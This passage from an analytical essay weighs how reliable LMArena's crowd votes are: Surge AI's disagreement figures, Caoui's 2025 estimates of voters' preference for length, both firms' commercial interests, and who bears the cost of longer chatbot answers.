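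What the 52% means depends on how Surge AI counted ties. If visitors and reviewers always had to choose a winner, coin tosses would produce 50% disagreement, and the votes would be worthless by Surge AI's standard. But Arena's visitors can also call a tie or say that both answers are bad. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) gives the share of English-language votes for each of the four outcomes. Two people who voted at random in those proportions would disagree about 72% of the time, so 52% would then be much better than chance.

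Other data suggest that visitors aren't voting at random. Experts agreed with Search Arena's visitors more often than they would by chance, and in Caoui's analysis of Arena votes from 2024 and 2025, visitors tended to prefer models with higher scores on an index of standard tests. A model with a ten-point lead on this 100-point index should win about 58% of decisive votes against an otherwise identical rival. Many individual votes could still be as careless as the one about cake pans. Combining votes into a ranking averages out random errors, but it doesn't remove any preference for length that careless voters share.

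Surge AI also has a financial interest in the argument. It was the platform advertising $300 an hour for experts in law, medicine and finance, and it profits when developers conclude that free votes are worthless. A count of disagreements by its own reviewers therefore shouldn't settle how bad the votes are. Its examples may still be right, and its criticism that voters have no incentive to check is sound.

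The case for Arena is that paid experts and fixed tests have limits too. Zhang's (2025) *LMArena*, a profile for the investment firm Contrary, describes Arena as a response to academic tests that rarely reflect how people use chatbots. About three-quarters of the questions submitted each day are new, so developers can't train on the answers in advance. Visitors also judge answers to questions they chose to ask. A hired expert may be better at spotting an error but can only guess whether the visitor wanted a short reply. Arena also corrects its main ranking for style, though this correction can't show which answers were true.

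Arena also has commercial interests. It raised $100 million in May 2025, and according to Zhang its main customers are the companies whose models it ranks, which pay for private evaluations. They value the ranking for publicity as well as for testing. Arena has a reason to correct for style, because a reputation for rewarding padding would damage its product, but it has less reason to tell customers that votes are a poor measure of quality. Both companies would probably deny that revenue affects their views of human judgment. The conflict of interest is an inference from their business models, and neither prices nor votes can demonstrate it.

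### Who pays for long answers and who gains

Caoui found that the average answer on Arena grew from 563 tokens in the summer of 2024 to 995 in the spring and summer of 2025. The average number of bold passages rose from 6 to 18, and the share of answers with an emoji rose from 2% to 15%. Different models and a somewhat different mix of questions account for part of the change, so it doesn't prove that developers lengthened answers to win votes.

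Developers had a reason to make answers longer. Caoui estimated how much visitors valued each feature of an answer, allowing tastes to differ between people and between questions. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that roughly 600 extra tokens won as many votes as a ten-point lead on the index of test scores. This overstates the effect of length because, as Caoui acknowledges, longer answers are often more complete and the estimates can't separate the two. But developers can benefit from length without knowing why it wins votes. Zhang puts the cost of training a leading model at upwards of $100 million, whereas asking an existing model for more detail costs almost nothing.

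Visitors to Arena don't pay for those tokens. Business customers usually pay for each token, so a wordy model raises their bills and the developer's revenue. Developers cover the cost of free chatbots, and Caoui cites a report that only about 5% of ChatGPT's users subscribed in 2025. A developer with hundreds of millions of free users therefore has a financial reason to keep answers short, which works against the incentive to win votes. The available data don't show which incentive is stronger.

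Readers probably bear the larger cost. The increase from 563 to 995 tokens is about 320 words, which cost less than half a cent to generate at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. Reading them takes about 80 seconds at 240 words a minute. At $15 an hour, that time is worth $0.34, nearly 80 times the cost of generating the words. A reader who skims loses less, and one who needed the extra detail may lose nothing. But no invoice includes this time, and Arena's voters barely notice it.

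Waiting is the one burden that voters do bear. Caoui found that, among models with equal test scores, visitors were less likely to choose those that reason at length before answering, and suggests that they disliked the delay. This explanation is uncertain because the Arena data don't include response times and Scale AI's users seemed to prefer slower answers.

Caoui also used the votes to estimate that users became better off by $37 to $53 a month each between July 2024 and July 2025. The models' greater intelligence accounted for 61% of the average gain, and style, including length, accounted for the rest. The estimated value of the added length is probably too high, because the votes leave out most of the time people spend reading.

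The average also hides disagreement among users. Caoui estimates that the typical taste for length is well above zero, but that tastes vary widely. If they are normally distributed, as the study assumes, about a quarter of visitors would prefer a shorter answer to an average question. A developer who gives everyone the length that wins the most votes makes the product worse for those people, and a ranking based on total votes won't show it.
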